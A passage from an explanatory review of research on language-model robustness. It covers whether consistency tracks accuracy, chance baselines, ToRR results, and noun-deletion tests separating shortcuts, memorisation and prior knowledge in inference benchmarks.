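Most of this relationship probably reflects differences between datasets. Nearly nine-tenths of the variation in accuracy in the paper's results is between datasets rather than between models on the same dataset. Datasets also affect consistency directly. IMDB and BoolQ, for example, have only two possible answers, so a model has fewer other answers to switch to. The 92.4% is therefore good evidence that models are more consistent on easier datasets, but much weaker evidence that the more accurate of two models will be more consistent.

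The paper's own exception shows that choosing between models on accuracy alone can miss a large difference in consistency. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by about one point in accuracy, but gpt-oss-120b was consistent on 78% of items and gpt-oss-20b on 56%. With 100 items, a 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also compared their results with a chance baseline. If a model has a 90% chance of answering each version of a question correctly, independently of the others, it gets all 24 versions right about 8% of the time (0.9^24). Real models were far more consistent, which the researchers take as evidence of robustness beyond what high accuracy would produce. But the baseline assumes that every item is equally hard for the model. A model that always solves the same 90 of 100 items is consistent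 on at least 90% of them. Beating the 8% baseline shows only that mistakes tend to fall on the same items, as they would in any test with easy and hard questions. Running one unchanged version 24 times would give a better baseline, because it would measure how often the answer changes without any edit.

The paper also examines results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables that scores robustness by how little a model's result on each item varies. On ToRR's financial questions, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score of 14 models, 63%, but an accuracy of 4%. The results of a model that nearly always fails can't vary much, so this case is an exception to the general trend.

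Ashury-Tahan and colleagues suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring robustness, since it is likely to improve along with accuracy. Their own experiments tested only light changes to prompts and settings and included no closed models, although the ToRR results cover several closed models from 2024. The evidence doesn't apply to adversarial attacks or rewrites that change the solution, as they partly acknowledge.

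Two studies that include newer closed models are less encouraging. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released over about two years, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Accuracy rose much more than the overall reliability score, although the formula used to measure consistency may account for part of the difference. Most models handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but they still differed considerably on paraphrased instructions. Romanou and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 clearly more accurate but only slightly more robust. Reasoning corrected 2.4 times as many answers as it spoiled, while the model's average drop after word-level edits shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

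### When stability is a fault

A model should lose accuracy when an edit removes the information needed to answer a question. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) tested this with natural language inference, where a model judges how a sentence relates to a given text. Among other changes, they deleted all the nouns. In earlier work, people found many items altered this way difficult or impossible to label.

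They measured how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

share retained = (accuracy on altered text − chance) / (accuracy on original text − chance)

GPT-4o's accuracy on the inference dataset MNLI fell from 81.5% to about 60.6% when nouns were removed from the text. Guessing scores 33.3%, so the model kept about 56% of its advantage over guessing. Every system that answered without first reasoning kept 36 to 72% of its advantage on MNLI but only 14 to 29% on *Adversarial NLI*, whose writers tried to fool strong models. The one reasoning model, Grok 4.7, kept 43% on MNLI and 38% on *Adversarial NLI*.

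The scoring method also affected this result. With nouns removed from the MNLI items, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them and, judged by its raw answers, retained 22% of its advantage. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis then corrected for the model's preference for one answer by subtracting its average score for each answer before choosing the highest, which raised the share to 49%. Some of the apparent loss therefore came from a shift towards one answer rather than from lost information.

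The models might remain accurate because they memorised the items, or because the items contain clues that survive the deletion, such as negation words that often mark contradictions. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested memorisation by checking whether the first text of each item appeared in a public collection of pretraining data. They made 80 comparisons between items with and without a match, across four open models, four test sets and five kinds of edit. In seven comparisons, the confidence interval for the difference excluded zero, where chance alone would produce about four, and these differences went in both directions. The average difference was −0.8 points, which gave no sign that having seen the text made models more robust. The search covered only exact matches in the data for an earlier version of two of the models, and too few matches included the second sentence to test memorisation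 of whole items.

To test whether the second sentence alone gave away the answer, they trained a simple classifier on it. The classifier was right on 54.3% of MNLI items, and they called these easy and the rest hard. When they removed nouns, three open models lost 2.0 to 7.5 points less on the easy items than on the hard ones. When they kept only nouns and verbs, which removes words such as "not" and "never", the same models lost 2.3 to 4.4 points more on the easy items. This reversal is good evidence that the models had been relying on such words. The hosted models didn't show this pattern on MNLI, and without nouns GPT-4o lost 9.2 points more on the easy items.

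The strongest test used 368 new items based on recent Wikipedia text, which none of the models could have seen. Some items imitated MNLI's style, and others avoided its best-known clues. When nouns were removed, all eight language models retained more on the MNLI-style items (50 to 75%) than on the items without those clues (37 to 57%). When only nouns and verbs were left, all seven models tested retained more on the items without those clues. Memorisation cannot explain either result. The comparison is imperfect because the items without those clues had longer second sentences and most items were checked by only one volunteer.

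A model may be able to answer without the text because it already knows the subject, as well as by using clues in the wording. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with supporting passages, models retained 64 to 89% of their advantage over chance without the passages. A classifier that saw only the questions did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models were probably using biomedical knowledge rather than clues in the wording. Such knowledge is useful for answering medical questions, but relying on it is a fault when the test is meant to measure whether a model reads the evidence. To find out whether a score reflects knowledge or reading, a tester can run the model without the passage, and then with a passage that supports the opposite answer.
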